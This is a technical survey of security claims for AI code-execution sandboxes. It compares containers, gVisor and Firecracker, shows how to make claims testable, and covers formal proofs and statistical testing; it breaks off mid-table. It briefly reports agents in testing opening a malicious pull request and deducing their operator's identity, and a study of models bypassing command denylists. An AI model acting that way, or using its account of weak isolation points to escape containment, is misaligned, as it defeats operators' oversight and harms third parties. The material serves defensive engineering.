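# Security claims for AI code sandboxes: implementation detail, hardening guidance and independent testing

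## What a sandbox is and what a security claim about it must state

A code sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can read, change and contact, and what resources it can use up. People use one to run untrusted code, meaning code they don't assume is correct or harmless, whoever or whatever wrote it. AI Engineer's online reference chapter *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation* points out that "untrusted" describes the precaution rather than the author, so a colleague's buggy script may get the same treatment as malware. The techniques are decades old; in 1968, IBM gave users of one of its mainframes separate virtual machines on shared hardware.

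AI products have created many new uses for sandboxes. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, which often include a command line. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists what then runs on a developer's machine: shell commands that the model wrote, scripts that it fetched and plugins of unknown origin. These can cause harm even if the model is not malicious. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, mentions prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or file steers the model. It also mentions invented package names, where the model tries to install a library that does not exist and instead installs malware that an attacker has published under that name. Organisations that test models for dangerous abilities have a further reason for caution. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the British government's AI Security Institute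 (AISI), notes that the commands in such a test come directly from the system under suspicion.

Most people think first of an escape, in which code in the sandbox gains access to another sandbox or to the host, the machine and operating system on which the sandbox runs. Much of the possible damage needs no escape. Code can send out any data that the operator let it read. It can use a password or access token left within its reach, and the login will appear valid to the service that receives it. It can loop forever, or fill a disk with tiny files, until other programs on the machine lack the resources to run. If an operator reuses a sandbox for different users, a later user may find what an earlier one left behind. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives this risk as the reason to destroy each sandbox after its session.

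Two cases from AISI show how far harm can spread over a network. In July 2026, an agent being tested there opened a malicious pull request (a proposed code change) on a real public software project. In a separate exercise, AISI blocked an agent's outside network access, except for internal relays to language models, and asked it to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified the institute from domain names in network settings and certificates, and it also inferred the operator's full name.

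### Kernels and the three engine classes

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls hardware, files, processes and the network. To use any of these, an ordinary program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel to do something privileged, such as open a file. *Isolation Levels*, a guide to the software that the evaluation group METR uses to test AI agents, explains that code that takes over a kernel controls everything running on it. So a good first question about any sandbox is which kernel receives the program's system calls.

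A container is a set of ordinary processes that share the host's kernel but have a restricted view of the host. Linux hides other processes and files from them, limits their use of memory and processor time, and can filter which system calls they make. In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), engineers at Amazon Web Services, explain why this filter is never very tight. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, but a typical Ubuntu installation of 2015 needed 224 to run without problems, so blocking more calls breaks more software. The operator has to trust the entire host kernel and the runtime that sets up the container. AI Engineer describes a 2024 flaw in runc, a widely used container runtime, that could let a process in a container reach the host's files. The flaw occurred during setup, before the final restrictions took effect.

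A userspace kernel handles system calls in place of the host's kernel. The best-known one, gVisor, is an ordinary program on the host that answers most system calls itself. When a sandboxed process asks for its own process number, gVisor looks it up in a private table without calling the host's kernel. Other requests do lead to calls on the host. For example, if one sandboxed process waits for data from another, gVisor may need the host's kernel to do the waiting. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the main component, the Sentry, cannot create network sockets on the host unless host networking is switched on, and cannot open files there unless a setting called directfs is on. A helper process called the Gofer manages the container's file system and gives the Sentry files on request. An attacker trying to reach the host through the kernel would have to defeat both the Sentry and the host's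 kernel, which share no code. The operator still trusts the Sentry, the Gofer and the host's kernel, and relies on the host for network policy, resource limits and defence against side channels, which are leaks through the timing or other physical traces of shared hardware.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and few virtual devices. The design treats this inner kernel as untrusted, so the untrusted code may use all of its features or even take it over. The code is separated from the host by the processor's support for virtualisation, a part of Linux called KVM, and a virtual machine monitor, the program that imitates disks and network cards. Firecracker, Amazon's monitor, had about 50,000 lines of code in 2020, against more than 1.4 million for QEMU, the general-purpose alternative. KVM added another 120,000 lines, and Firecracker also relies on the host's kernel for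 scheduling, memory and storage. A wrapper called the jailer confines Firecracker to 24 system calls and a list of permitted device commands, in case an attacker breaks into it.

Some systems instead isolate code inside a language runtime, as browsers do with JavaScript. Agache and colleagues ruled this out for Amazon because its customers need to run arbitrary Linux programs. Agents that install packages and compile software have much the same need.

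A sandbox's security depends on more than which of the three classes it belongs to. The class determines which interface an attacker faces first, but the quality of the code behind that interface, and how it is configured, can vary a great deal within a class. It is therefore consistent for gVisor's introduction to call virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation" and for its *Security Model* to warn against assuming that virtualisation hardware by itself makes a system more or less secure.

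### Engine and product

The engine is the software that isolates the code, such as runc, gVisor or Firecracker. The product is what a customer runs, with its own version, defaults and surrounding services. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) distinguishes between the two throughout its comparison of five products. The distinction matters because an engine's developers may fix a flaw long before a given product ships the fix.

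"Built on Firecracker" can therefore describe products with different protections. Amazon's services start Firecracker inside the jailer. Crabbox, a tool that can also launch Firecracker microVMs, does not yet support the jailer and so lacks that barrier; its readiness check fails if a user configures one. A product may also add protections that its engine lacks. Docker's *Isolation layers* lists five layers for the company's agent sandboxes. One is the microVM, and the others concern the network, a private copy of Docker's container software, the shared workspace and a relay for credentials. A customer could lose data through a flaw in any of the other four even if the engine worked perfectly.

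Security also depends on who operates the product. E2B, which sells sandboxes for agents, offers the same runtime as a managed cloud service, in the customer's own cloud account, or self-hosted. A customer who self-hosts must apply the patches, and evidence about how well E2B runs its own servers is of no use to them.

Readers can infer even less about security from the label "sandbox" than from the engine's name. Inspect, AISI's framework for testing models, has a sandbox type called "local". METR's software does not allow it at any isolation level, because commands run in it would have access to the credentials and files of the program running the test.

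### The parts of a testable claim

A security claim is testable if a stranger can work out what observation would prove it false. To be testable, a claim about a sandbox must state eight things: the assets to protect, the attacker, the boundary, the exact version and configuration, the permitted network contact, the trusted computing base, the remaining assumptions and a date.

The assets might be host files, credentials, internal services, other customers' data or the machine's capacity. A threat model states which assets must be protected, who the attacker is and what they can already do. The developers of BoxLite 0.9.5, software that runs code in virtual machines, assume an attacker who fully controls the code inside the virtual machine, can attempt any operation available there and knows BoxLite's internals. A month of trouble-free use by honest customers would provide almost no evidence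 that BoxLite can withstand such an attacker.

The boundary is the line that an attacker must not cross, and it is often not where the customer expects. Docker runs agents in microVMs, but some of the tools they call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, run on the host. Docker tells users to treat those tools as trusted. Agents can also use files to affect programs outside the boundary. NVIDIA recommends that operators block agents from writing to configuration files in any location, because the programs that use those files often run outside the sandbox. All such programs belong in the trusted computing base, which consists of the components that must work correctly for the isolation to hold.

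A security claim should state the sandbox's configuration as precisely as its version number. In 2020 the gVisor project described an optional network mode that is faster because it uses the host's network code, and acknowledged that it "weakens gVisor's security model" by exposing more of the host. The project also ships a command for trying gVisor out, which by default lets the sandboxed program read the host's entire file system. Testing gVisor with that command would give different results from testing it as a container runtime, though both could accurately be reported as tests of gVisor. Andronchik and Lokhmakov address this by fixing the host machine, its kernel and the product versions, and by creating each sandbox with no optional settings.

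Network access needs its own entry because it can undo the other protections. METR's software has a level called "strict", at which a sandbox starts with no internet access. Adding a single asterisk to the list of allowed addresses opens the whole internet on every port, but the level is still "strict". Some model providers also run web search or code execution on their own servers, where the sandbox's rules don't apply, and METR advises its users to count any such tool as network access.

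The remaining assumptions are those the claim relies on but nobody has checked. Agache and colleagues state, for example, that Firecracker does not address attacks that exploit power use or temperature, and that anyone who adopts it needs a separate plan for them. The date matters because everything else on the list becomes outdated. The Firecracker project, for example, typically publishes a new version every one or two months.

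### One customer or many

Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume a single tenant, meaning one operator running untrusted code on infrastructure it trusts. They leave out separation between customers, processor side channels, and attacks on the service that starts and manages the sandboxes. They write that a reader with a different threat model "needs a different evidence base".

This is a large exclusion. A party that owns every sandbox on a machine mostly wants to know whether its host is safe. If several customers share the machine, an attacker can also target another customer's data, and may reach it without touching the host's files. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* treats attacks by one user on another and attacks by a user on the host as separate threat models. It further divides attacks between users by whether the two users take turns on a processor core or run on shared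 hardware at the same time. Leftover files and memory can also expose data when customers use the same sandbox in succession, and so can shared permissions. AI Engineer reports that Amazon's Lambda service has a mode that reserves each running environment for one tenant, but all the tenants of a function still act under the same set of cloud permissions, so code from one may be able to use those permissions to reach another's stored data.

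Before Firecracker, Amazon relied on containers to separate a single Lambda customer's functions from each other. It would not rely on them to separate customers, so it put different customers in different virtual machines. A test showing that the containers were adequate between one customer's functions would not have shown that they were adequate between customers.

### Rewriting a marketing line

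E2B describes its software as a way to run AI-generated code in "secure isolated sandboxes". Suppose a hypothetical vendor advertises a product that "runs AI code in a secure, isolated sandbox". No test could refute this claim, because it doesn't specify who the sandbox is secure against or what the code is isolated from. Suppose the product also starts one Firecracker microVM per session, serves many customers and lets code download Python packages. The vendor could first state the conditions its claims cover: release 3.2 with default settings, a named Firecracker version and host kernel, an attacker with full administrative control inside the microVM, and the date of the check. It could then make six statements. Most of the checks are adapted from AI Engineer's list for matching promises to tests.

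| Statement | Check that could refute it |
|---|---|
| Each session has its own microVM, and Firecracker runs inside the jailer at the stated version. | Inspect the running processes, versions and settings on production hosts, and look for any exception. |
| Code in a session cannot read or change files on the host. | Put marker files on the host and let skilled testers with full control of a microVM try to reach them. |
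| Code can contact the Python package index and no other address. | Try direct numerical addresses, redirects, private networks and the internal address from which cloud machines collect their credentials. |
| No reusable credential enters the microVM. | Search its memory, files and settings for tokens that the vendor has issued for the test. |
| A session cannot exceed two processor cores, 4 GB of memory, 10 GB of disk or 30 minutes, and its neighbours keep their normal speed. | Try to exhaust each resource in turn while measuring a neighbouring session. |
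| Nothing from one customer's session is readable in another's, at the same time or later. | Plant recognisable data as one customer, then search for it as another, both during the first session and after it ends. |

Some of the six claims are easier to settle by checking than others. Inspection can come close to settling the first if it covers every host. The second is much harder, because a successful attack refutes it but a failed one shows only that these testers found no way through in the time they had. Supporting it requires several kinds of evidence, which an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to claim, can tie together. For the third, a common shortcut is to show the customer a file of network rules, which proves only that the rules were written. The running configuration proves that the system loaded them, but only a blocked connection attempt shows that they work,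 and only for the addresses tried.

Below the six items, the vendor would list the assumptions it has not tested, such as that KVM and the processor have no unknown flaws and that staff who can log in to the hosts are honest. A customer who cannot accept one of these assumptions would then know before signing.

### Production and research

Researchers could make the same six statements about a prototype, but the statements would need to hold only once, on a machine described well enough for others to repeat the test. A vendor needs them to hold on every host and after every update, with other people's data at stake. This requires evidence about maintenance that a prototype doesn't need.

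A security claim about a sandbox in production must cover how the operator patches it, what it does when a protection is missing, and who monitors it. Agache and colleagues describe how Amazon built a way to update Firecracker and the host and guest kernels quickly, by replacing each host's whole software image, and then to audit that the update had reached the entire fleet. Without that audit, a claim that production runs a particular version is a guess. METR's software refuses to start a run at the strict level if it cannot apply every control, and users must request exceptions by name. One exception lets a sandbox use a graphics processor, but that part of the sandbox then runs as an ordinary container on the shared kernel. A production claim must cover such exceptions because customers will use them. In the July 2026 incident, AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving a test system, the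 team began its review within minutes, and the institute stopped all related evaluations.

Research can also call for stronger isolation. AISI offers full virtual machines for its high-risk evaluations and plain containers for getting started, and it leaves the choice to the people responsible for each test. Firecracker's developers consider a long list of side-channel protections necessary in a public cloud, including switching off a processor feature that lets two programs share a core, but they accept that users in less demanding settings may skip some of them to gain speed. A laboratory that runs only its own code on its own machine can skip some of them and still make an honest claim about its host, but a company that sells the same setup to strangers cannot make the same claim.

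## What argument, proof and statistics can establish

A successful attack shows that a sandbox is insecure, but years without one don't show that it is secure, because an attack may still succeed later. Cormac Herley's *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) uses this asymmetry to argue that no observation can refute a claim that a security feature is necessary. To refute the claim that any sandbox without feature X is insecure, a critic would have to show that some sandbox without X is secure, which observation can't establish. The claim that X is sufficient can be refuted by a single successful attack on a sandbox with X.

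As a result, security advice tends to grow. A new attack can justify adding a measure, but no observation can justify dropping one. Herley used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This does not refute the advice that passwords must be longer, since somebody may guess his tomorrow. Similarly, ten years without a container escape would not refute the claim that AI-generated code needs a microVM, although an escape would refute the claim that containers are enough.

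Claims that a measure merely improves security are often hard to disprove too. Herley gives the example of lifeboats, which make no difference to a voyage unless the ship sinks. Similarly, Firecracker's jailer matters only once an attacker has broken into Firecracker, so equal numbers of incidents with and without it would not show that it is useless.

One reply is that people can make narrower claims. "No program in this microVM will read the marker file before 1 March" can turn out false, and the outcome will be known by that date. Herley accepts this. The argument applies to predictions without a time limit, and Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. Those conditions must be definite, because someone defending a claim about "a sufficiently motivated attacker" can always reply that the attackers so far lacked motivation.

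The reply succeeds, but a refutable claim may still have little support. A claim that nobody has tried to refute is just as refutable as one that has withstood years of skilled attack. A sandbox can also meet every goal on its list and still fail if an attacker uses a method the list doesn't cover. Customers therefore need to know how hard people have tried to break the sandbox, and by what methods.

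### How researchers have tested their sandboxes

In *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing*, Maass and colleagues (2016) examined 67 papers that each presented a new sandbox, taken from ten years of five leading conferences on security and operating systems. They recorded each paper's claims and whether the support was proof, mathematical analysis, standard benchmarks, case studies or argument in prose.

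Few papers included proofs. Six proved that a mechanism enforced a fixed policy, and the only other proofs concerned data flow. Another 29 papers used one kind of experiment and supported their other claims by argument. Maass and colleagues summarise many of these arguments as "Our sandbox is secure because the design is secure." Of 42 papers that tested security by experiment, 22 used unpublished material, such as unidentified exploits, so nobody could compare the results with those for another sandbox. Tests of speed improved over the decade (the rank correlation between quality and year was 0.30), but tests of security did not (−0.02). One likely reason is that slowdown is easy to measure.

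These findings describe research prototypes, and the researchers found only four cases in which industry had adopted a prototype or its technique. The sample ends in 2014, before the public release of gVisor and Firecracker. The grading involved judgement, and the researchers did not measure how often two readers agreed.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a newer survey, found a similar gap in work on AI agents. It sorted 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 into 17 categories. Five papers proposed ways to isolate agents and six proposed ways to control their permissions. All eleven tested against their own attacks, and none compared an isolation design with a permission system on a shared benchmark. One of the five isolation papers reported that its sandbox intercepted 100% of high-risk commands.

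Defences can do much worse when someone other than their developers supplies the test. Rashidi's survey describes ShellSieve, a study of 1,709 denylists, which are lists of commands that an agent may not run. Its researchers collected the lists from public projects, had a language model propose ways around them and ran the proposals in a sandbox. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile. A denylist is a far weaker barrier than a separate kernel, so we can't infer anything about microVMs from these rates, but they are a reason to give less weight to perfect scores against attacks that a defence's own developers wrote. Rashidi's search was not exhaustive, and eight of the survey's categories contain only one paper each. Rashidi checked that the papers existed and claimed what the survey reports, but did not repeat their experiments.

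### Assurance cases

Where proof isn't feasible, Maass and colleagues recommend structured arguments, including assurance cases. Engineers developed such arguments after fatal accidents in which people had failed to think through the safety of physical systems. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* (2010) defines a claim as a statement that people can evaluate as true or false, and which may divide into sub-claims. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

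The hypothetical vendor from the previous section has a product that runs each session in a Firecracker microVM. The claim is that code in a session cannot read or change files on the host. The argument is that the code could reach those files by only three routes: a folder the product shares on purpose, a flaw in Firecracker, or a flaw in KVM or the processor. Each sub-claim in the argument rules out one of these routes.

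| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The product shares no host folder with the microVM. | Settings read from running hosts on a stated date | Other hosts have the same settings. |
| An attacker who takes over Firecracker still cannot reach the host's files. | A test in which skilled attackers start with control of the Firecracker process | The host's kernel enforces the jailer's limits. |
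| KVM and the processor keep the microVM's memory separate from the host's. | Records showing that the vendor has fixed every known flaw | There is no serious unknown flaw. |

The layout helps a reviewer find the weak point. Suppose a reviewer notices that a helper program on the host unpacks files from finished sessions. This is a fourth route, so the argument fails even though all the evidence in the table is sound. The format does not guarantee that the list of routes is complete, so reviewers should spend much of their effort looking for missing ones.

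Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. Under this rule, an excellent attack test would not make up for settings that nobody has checked for a year. They illustrate the proposed rule with four examples. Its main merit is that vendors cannot average good evidence with missing evidence.

### What a formal proof covers

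A formal proof can cover every input a program might receive, while testing covers only some of them. Engineers write a specification of what the program should do and a mathematical model of how its code behaves, then prove that the model always meets the specification. Software called a proof checker verifies each step of the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel that contains only the functions that need full control of the machine. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code and 480,000 lines of proof. Its team spent two person-years designing and writing it and eleven proving it correct. The proofs show that the C code does what the specification requires, and that the kernel can prevent programs in separate partitions from interfering with each other.

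HACMS, a programme of the American military research agency DARPA, tested that separation. At the start, a team of professional attackers found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle in the programme. Engineers then rebuilt a small drone's software, using seL4 to separate the critical functions from an ordinary Linux system that ran a camera application. The attackers had six weeks, the source code and full administrative control of the Linux partition. They destroyed the camera application but could not break out of the partition or disturb the flight. This is unusually good evidence because it combines a proof with an independent attack on the same boundary. However, only one team attacked the drone, for a limited time, and physical attacks were out of scope.

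seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs assume is correct, including about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware itself. The proofs also assume that any device able to write directly to memory is absent or behaves properly. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing side channels. On some processors, the proofs do not need to assume that the compiler, which turns C into machine code, is correct, because another tool proves that the machine code matches the source.

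Amazon has applied the method to a commercial cloud. Its engineers moved the isolation code in their hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) into a small component called the Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of the hypervisor must send a request to this component before it accesses a customer's virtual machine. The models and proofs, which Chong, Dockins and colleagues described at a 2026 conference, total about 330,000 lines.

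Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains how the engineers defined confidentiality mathematically. Two machines start out differing only in a private value, and an outside observer cannot tell them apart. If the observer can tell them apart after both run the same step, that step has leaked something about the private value. The theorem is that no step covered by the proof does this, apart from disclosures that the specification permits.

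The proof covers creating, running and removing virtual machines, along with some other operations. Chong and colleagues list the handling of PCI devices (such as network cards) and virtual interrupt controllers as future work. Saidi adds in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs assume the compiler and hardware are correct. AWS deals with leaks through shared processor parts by a separate design rule, described in its *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, that different customers' virtual machines never share a core or its nearest caches.

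Short descriptions often omit these conditions. Saidi calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor", although the proof covers only some operations of one component. In 2021, Columbia Engineering announced SeKVM, a verified version of KVM, and said verification shows that there are "no hidden security bugs to worry about". No proof can show this, because a proof rules out only violations of its specification, and only if its assumptions hold.

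The theorem may also cover a different boundary from the one a customer cares about. Suppose a company rents a virtual machine protected by the Nitro Isolation Engine and runs its own customers' code there in containers. The proof supports the separation between that machine and other Amazon customers' machines, but it does not cover the ordinary Linux kernel that the containers share.

Experience with other verified software suggests that proofs remove the errors they cover, and that the remaining errors lie outside the proofs. Fisher and colleagues describe a project that tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs. CompCert, a verified compiler, had bugs in an unverified part and in its hardware model, but six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no case in which its verified part produced wrong code. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then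 I found a bug* (2026) reports a similar result for a verified compression program. In 105 million runs, fuzzing found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in the software that ran the program, as well as a failure that the program's specification had not ruled out.

A proof also depends on the proof checker being correct. The seL4 project considers a checker error very unlikely, but two public examples emerged in 2026, both involving Lean, which is not the checker that seL4 and Amazon used. Openwall (2026) reports that in July somebody published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and that both Lean and an independent checker accepted it. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that let Lean accept an invalid proof of that theorem. An honest team is unlikely to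 hit such a bug by accident, but someone who wants an invalid proof accepted can search for one, so customers have more reason to worry about a proof from a supplier they don't trust.

Full verification takes a lot of work, and lighter methods prove less. Facebook's INFER tool can check the company's entire phone apps in about four hours, but it rules out only two kinds of error. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026) applies an automatic solver to AI sandbox infrastructure to look for certain arithmetic errors. A program that passes either check could still have other kinds of flaws.

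### Estimating from attempts and discoveries

When testers can't prove that a sandbox is secure, they can use repeated tests to bound the chance p that an attempt to break out succeeds. Suppose they make n independent attempts and all fail. The probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting it to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If p were higher, the probability of n failures would be below 5%, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on p.

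If 300 attack attempts all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts can expect ten successes, and the chance of having none is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The true rate may be far below 1%, or even zero, but 300 failed attempts cannot show that. To show with the same confidence that the risk of any success in 1,000 attempts is below 5%, testers would need about 58,000 attempts without a success. Similarly, a 100% interception rate means little without the number of commands tested. If a test used 50 commands, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 6%.

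The *Conference Report* on COMPASS '96, a meeting on computer assurance, describes an experiment in which researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden asked students to break into a computer system and measured how long they took. The times to a breach appeared to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours. Under that distribution, the chance of a breach in the next hour stays the same however long the attackers have already spent. A 12-hour test of such a system would find nothing about 5% of the time.

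A second method estimates how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in a sandbox and another finds 10, with 4 in common. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws. If it also found a third of all the flaws, there are about 30, which is 12 × 10 / 4. Together the teams found 18, so about 12 remain. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. With such small numbers the estimate is unstable. The estimated total would be 40 if the teams had 3 flaws in common and 24 if they had 5.

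The calculation assumes that whether one team finds a flaw has no bearing on whether the other does. In practice, some flaws are easier to find than others, which can make the estimate much too low. If a system has 6 easy flaws that every team finds, and 60 hard ones that each team has a 1-in-20 chance of finding, each team will find about 9, with about 6 in common. The formula then gives an estimate of 13 or 14 flaws, when there are 66. If the teams specialise in different parts of the system, their findings overlap less and the estimate can be much too high.

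In fuzzing, the Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next input will do something new. Suppose a fuzzer runs a million inputs and records which path each one takes through the code. If 50 of those paths occurred exactly once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. The reasoning is that any of the million inputs could have come last. The last input reveals a new path only if no other input took the same one, and this is true of 50 of the million.

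The next input has an estimated 1 in 20,000 chance of taking an unseen path, so its chance of triggering a flaw that lies only on unseen paths is at most roughly the same. The estimate does not show how many such flaws there are, because the same probability could come from one unseen path or from thousands of very rare ones. It also does not cover flaws on familiar paths that only particular data triggers.

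### Why an adaptive attacker breaks these estimates

These formulas assume that future attempts will resemble past ones. Fisher and colleagues point out that safety engineers often treat failures as random and independent, whereas a security threat is an informed opponent who can steer a system towards failure. Such an opponent will choose different attempts from those the testers made.

An attack's "1% chance per attempt" of succeeding reflects how the testers chose their attacks as much as it reflects the sandbox, because the same attack on the same software version with the same settings usually has the same result every time. Running one failed attack 300 times therefore gives little more evidence than running it once. Testing 300 different attacks gives a bound only for attacks chosen in the same way, whereas an attacker can study the source code, discard what has failed and concentrate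 on the weakest part. Once an attack works, it may work on nearly every attempt against every host with that version.

Capture–recapture fails in a similar way. If neither team knows how to test a processor's side channels, neither list can include flaws of that kind. The estimate then leaves them out, even though an attacker with the right skills may look for them first.

A fuzzer can be far less likely than an attacker to trigger the same flaw. Suppose a flaw appears only when an input contains one particular eight-byte value. A random eight-byte value has about 1 chance in 18 billion billion of matching it, but an attacker who reads the code can supply the right value on the first attempt. A low Good–Turing estimate would accurately forecast the fuzzer's results but would be no help in predicting whether this attacker succeeds.

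The formulas work better when the person using them controls the sampling. An operator can pick 300 hosts at random and check whether each one runs Firecracker inside the jailer. An outside attacker can't influence which hosts the operator picks, so if all 300 pass, the operator can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the fleet would fail the check. In a fleet of 10,000 hosts, that still allows about 100 without the jailer, and an attacker who can start thousands of sessions may well get one on such a host.

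## Published design and implementation documents

An operator can inspect its own hosts, but its customers usually can't, so they have to start from what the developers have published. Design documents don't show that a sandbox is secure, but an outsider can learn from good ones what to test and which result would disprove the developers' claims.

### What an outsider needs to know

| Item | Question that goes unanswered without it |
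|---|---|
| Architecture and trust boundaries | Which components must an attacker defeat to get out, and what can they reach after each one? |
| Engine version | Do the engine's known flaws affect this product? |
| System-call policy | How much of the host's kernel can an attacker reach, either directly or by taking over the engine? |
| File mounts (host folders visible in the sandbox) | Which host files can the code read or change without escaping? |
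| Network path | Where can the code send data, and what enforces the limit? |
| Credentials | Which passwords or tokens can the code read or use, and what do they unlock? |
| Life cycle and reuse | What might an earlier session leave behind for a later one? |
| Separation of customers | Do two customers share a kernel, a machine or a processor core? |
| Updates | How long does the product stay exposed after the engine's developers fix a flaw? |
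| Known limits | Which attacks have the developers not tried to stop? |

Andronchik and Lokhmakov found the default Firecracker version for self-hosting customers in E2B's public code, but recorded the version in E2B's hosted service as "opaque". Hosted customers therefore cannot look up whether they are affected when Firecracker's developers announce a flaw.

When a document leaves out a detail, readers may also assume the wrong thing. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no system-call filter on the container process they examined in Daytona, a product that uses runc. A reader might expect every container product to have one, because Agache and colleagues consider the filter the most important security boundary in a Linux container.

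The documentation can be short. Teaching slides from UT Austin list a sandbox's permissions in five lines, which cover what the program can see, how much of the machine's resources it can use, what it can request from the kernel, which folders it can access and which network it can reach. The sandbox denies anything not on the list, so a reviewer can question each permission separately.

The limits that these documents admit are often the most useful part for a customer. Union.ai's *Security model* warns that its list of permitted web addresses is not safe against an adversary, and recommends blocking the network whenever several customers run hostile code. It also rules out reusing an environment between customers, and does not cover side channels. The developers of QEMU, the general-purpose virtual machine monitor, limit their security support to virtual machines that use the processor's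 virtualisation features and a listed machine type. A customer with any other setup cannot assume that the developers will treat an escape from the virtual machine as a security bug.

A document can also assume that someone else has solved the hardest problem. Coproduct's *Threat Model (25k plan)*, written for a small project that runs AI agents, assumes that Firecracker isolates each virtual machine and that nobody has compromised the host's kernel. Firecracker's introduction, of which E2B keeps a copy, says that safe use by several customers depends on a "well configured Linux host operating system" and refers readers to a set-up guide. Responsibility therefore falls to whoever configures the host, and readers need to know who that is.

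### gVisor's documents

The main promise of gVisor's security model is that no system call passes directly from the application to the host. A component called the Sentry handles the calls instead, and Linux restrictions form a second layer that should contain an attacker who takes over the Sentry.

The developers have also published rules for their code. The Sentry, which is written in Go, may not contain any C code, and code that bypasses Go's safety checks must be in files whose names end in "unsafe.go". These rules are easier to check than most security promises because the source is public and anyone can search it for violations, but code that follows them can still have flaws.

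gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* defines what would count as a failure. It sorts security issues into ten types and attackers into seven levels, from someone who can only send network traffic to the sandbox up to someone who controls the host. To earn a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, an issue must generally meet three conditions:

- It crosses the sandbox's boundary.
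- The attacker did not control the sandbox's configuration at the start.
- The same thing would not happen in a sandbox without gVisor.

Under this policy, gVisor is at fault if code with full control of a sandbox reads an arbitrary file on the host or reliably crashes a neighbouring sandbox. It is not at fault if the code reads a folder that the operator chose to share, or crashes its own sandbox by using too much memory. Taking over the Sentry is a "notable bug" but not an escape, because the Linux restrictions still confine the attacker. A leak of customer files through a badly chosen shared folder would therefore have no gVisor CVE. The policy suggests that people who find such problems report them to the service that runs gVisor, since that service may have promised more protection than gVisor does.

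The security model leaves side channels, resource limits and network rules to the host and its operator. It also warns that if the sandbox can reach a vulnerable service over the network, an attacker may not need to escape the sandbox. According to gVisor (2019), the engine can separate different customers on one host if the operator has "properly configured" it. Its designers assumed that an attacker with enough time and resources could break any boundary. They aimed to make an attack require a lot of both, but this doesn't give customers a figure for how much.

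Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, groups containers into pods, and gVisor puts its boundary around each pod. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) explains that a flaw in gVisor could let code move between containers in the same pod without leaving the pod. A vendor that put two customers in one pod could truthfully advertise gVisor, but the barrier between those customers would be weaker than the one around the pod.

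Quoting a single sentence from these documents can overstate the security claim. For example, under the principles listed in the security model, the Sentry may not open new files or create new sockets on the host, but the list omits the two settings that lift these limits, directfs and host networking.

### Firecracker's documents

In its launch post for Firecracker, AWS described customers' workloads as both "sacred" and "malicious", meaning that the operator must protect each workload and also protect everyone else from it. Agache and colleagues claim that Firecracker is secure enough for Amazon to run many customers' code on the same hardware.

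Published design documents give reasons for design choices that an outsider can compare with the code. For example, Firecracker gives a microVM a virtual disk instead of sharing host folders with it, because file systems are large, complicated programs and this choice keeps untrusted code away from much of the host's kernel. Firecracker emulates only network cards, disks, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller, whereas QEMU supports more than 40 devices.

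The paper contains much less evidence about isolation than about speed. It has graphs and tables of start-up times, memory use, and disk and network performance, all with public data and scripts. It describes isolation as "stubbornly qualitative" and lists reasons for confidence in it: virtualisation, side-channel protections, the programming language Rust, and "extensive testing and validation", whose results it does not include. These reasons are sensible, but they are mostly the argument from design that Maass and colleagues found throughout academic work on sandboxes.

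The product built around Firecracker, not Firecracker itself, assigns microVMs to customers and determines when they are destroyed, so it needs its own documents. Agache and colleagues provide them for Lambda, the Amazon service that runs customers' functions on demand. Each microVM serves a single function and may last up to 12 hours, handling many requests one at a time. In their example, a function counts its own calls, and the count carries over from one request to the next. Amazon intends this, because all the requests belong to one customer's function. The claim "every session runs in Firecracker" would be true of Lambda, but it would also be true of an AI product that reused a microVM for different users.

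Lambda also has a program on each host that passes requests into the microVMs and collects the responses. Agache and colleagues describe the communication between this program and the microVM as important for security, because it connects a system shared by all customers to code from one of them. Another company's product would have its own version of this connection, which Firecracker's documents cannot cover.

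### Looking from inside a running sandbox

Customers can check some of a vendor's documents by running code in the product. In October 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code on the web, which runs its coding agent on remote servers. The next day, *Peeking Inside Claude Code on the Web's Sandbox*, by cw00h, described the environment from the inside. Claude ran ordinary inspection commands on request, without having to be tricked.

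| Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|
| A marker file that Docker usually creates | The code runs in a Docker container. |
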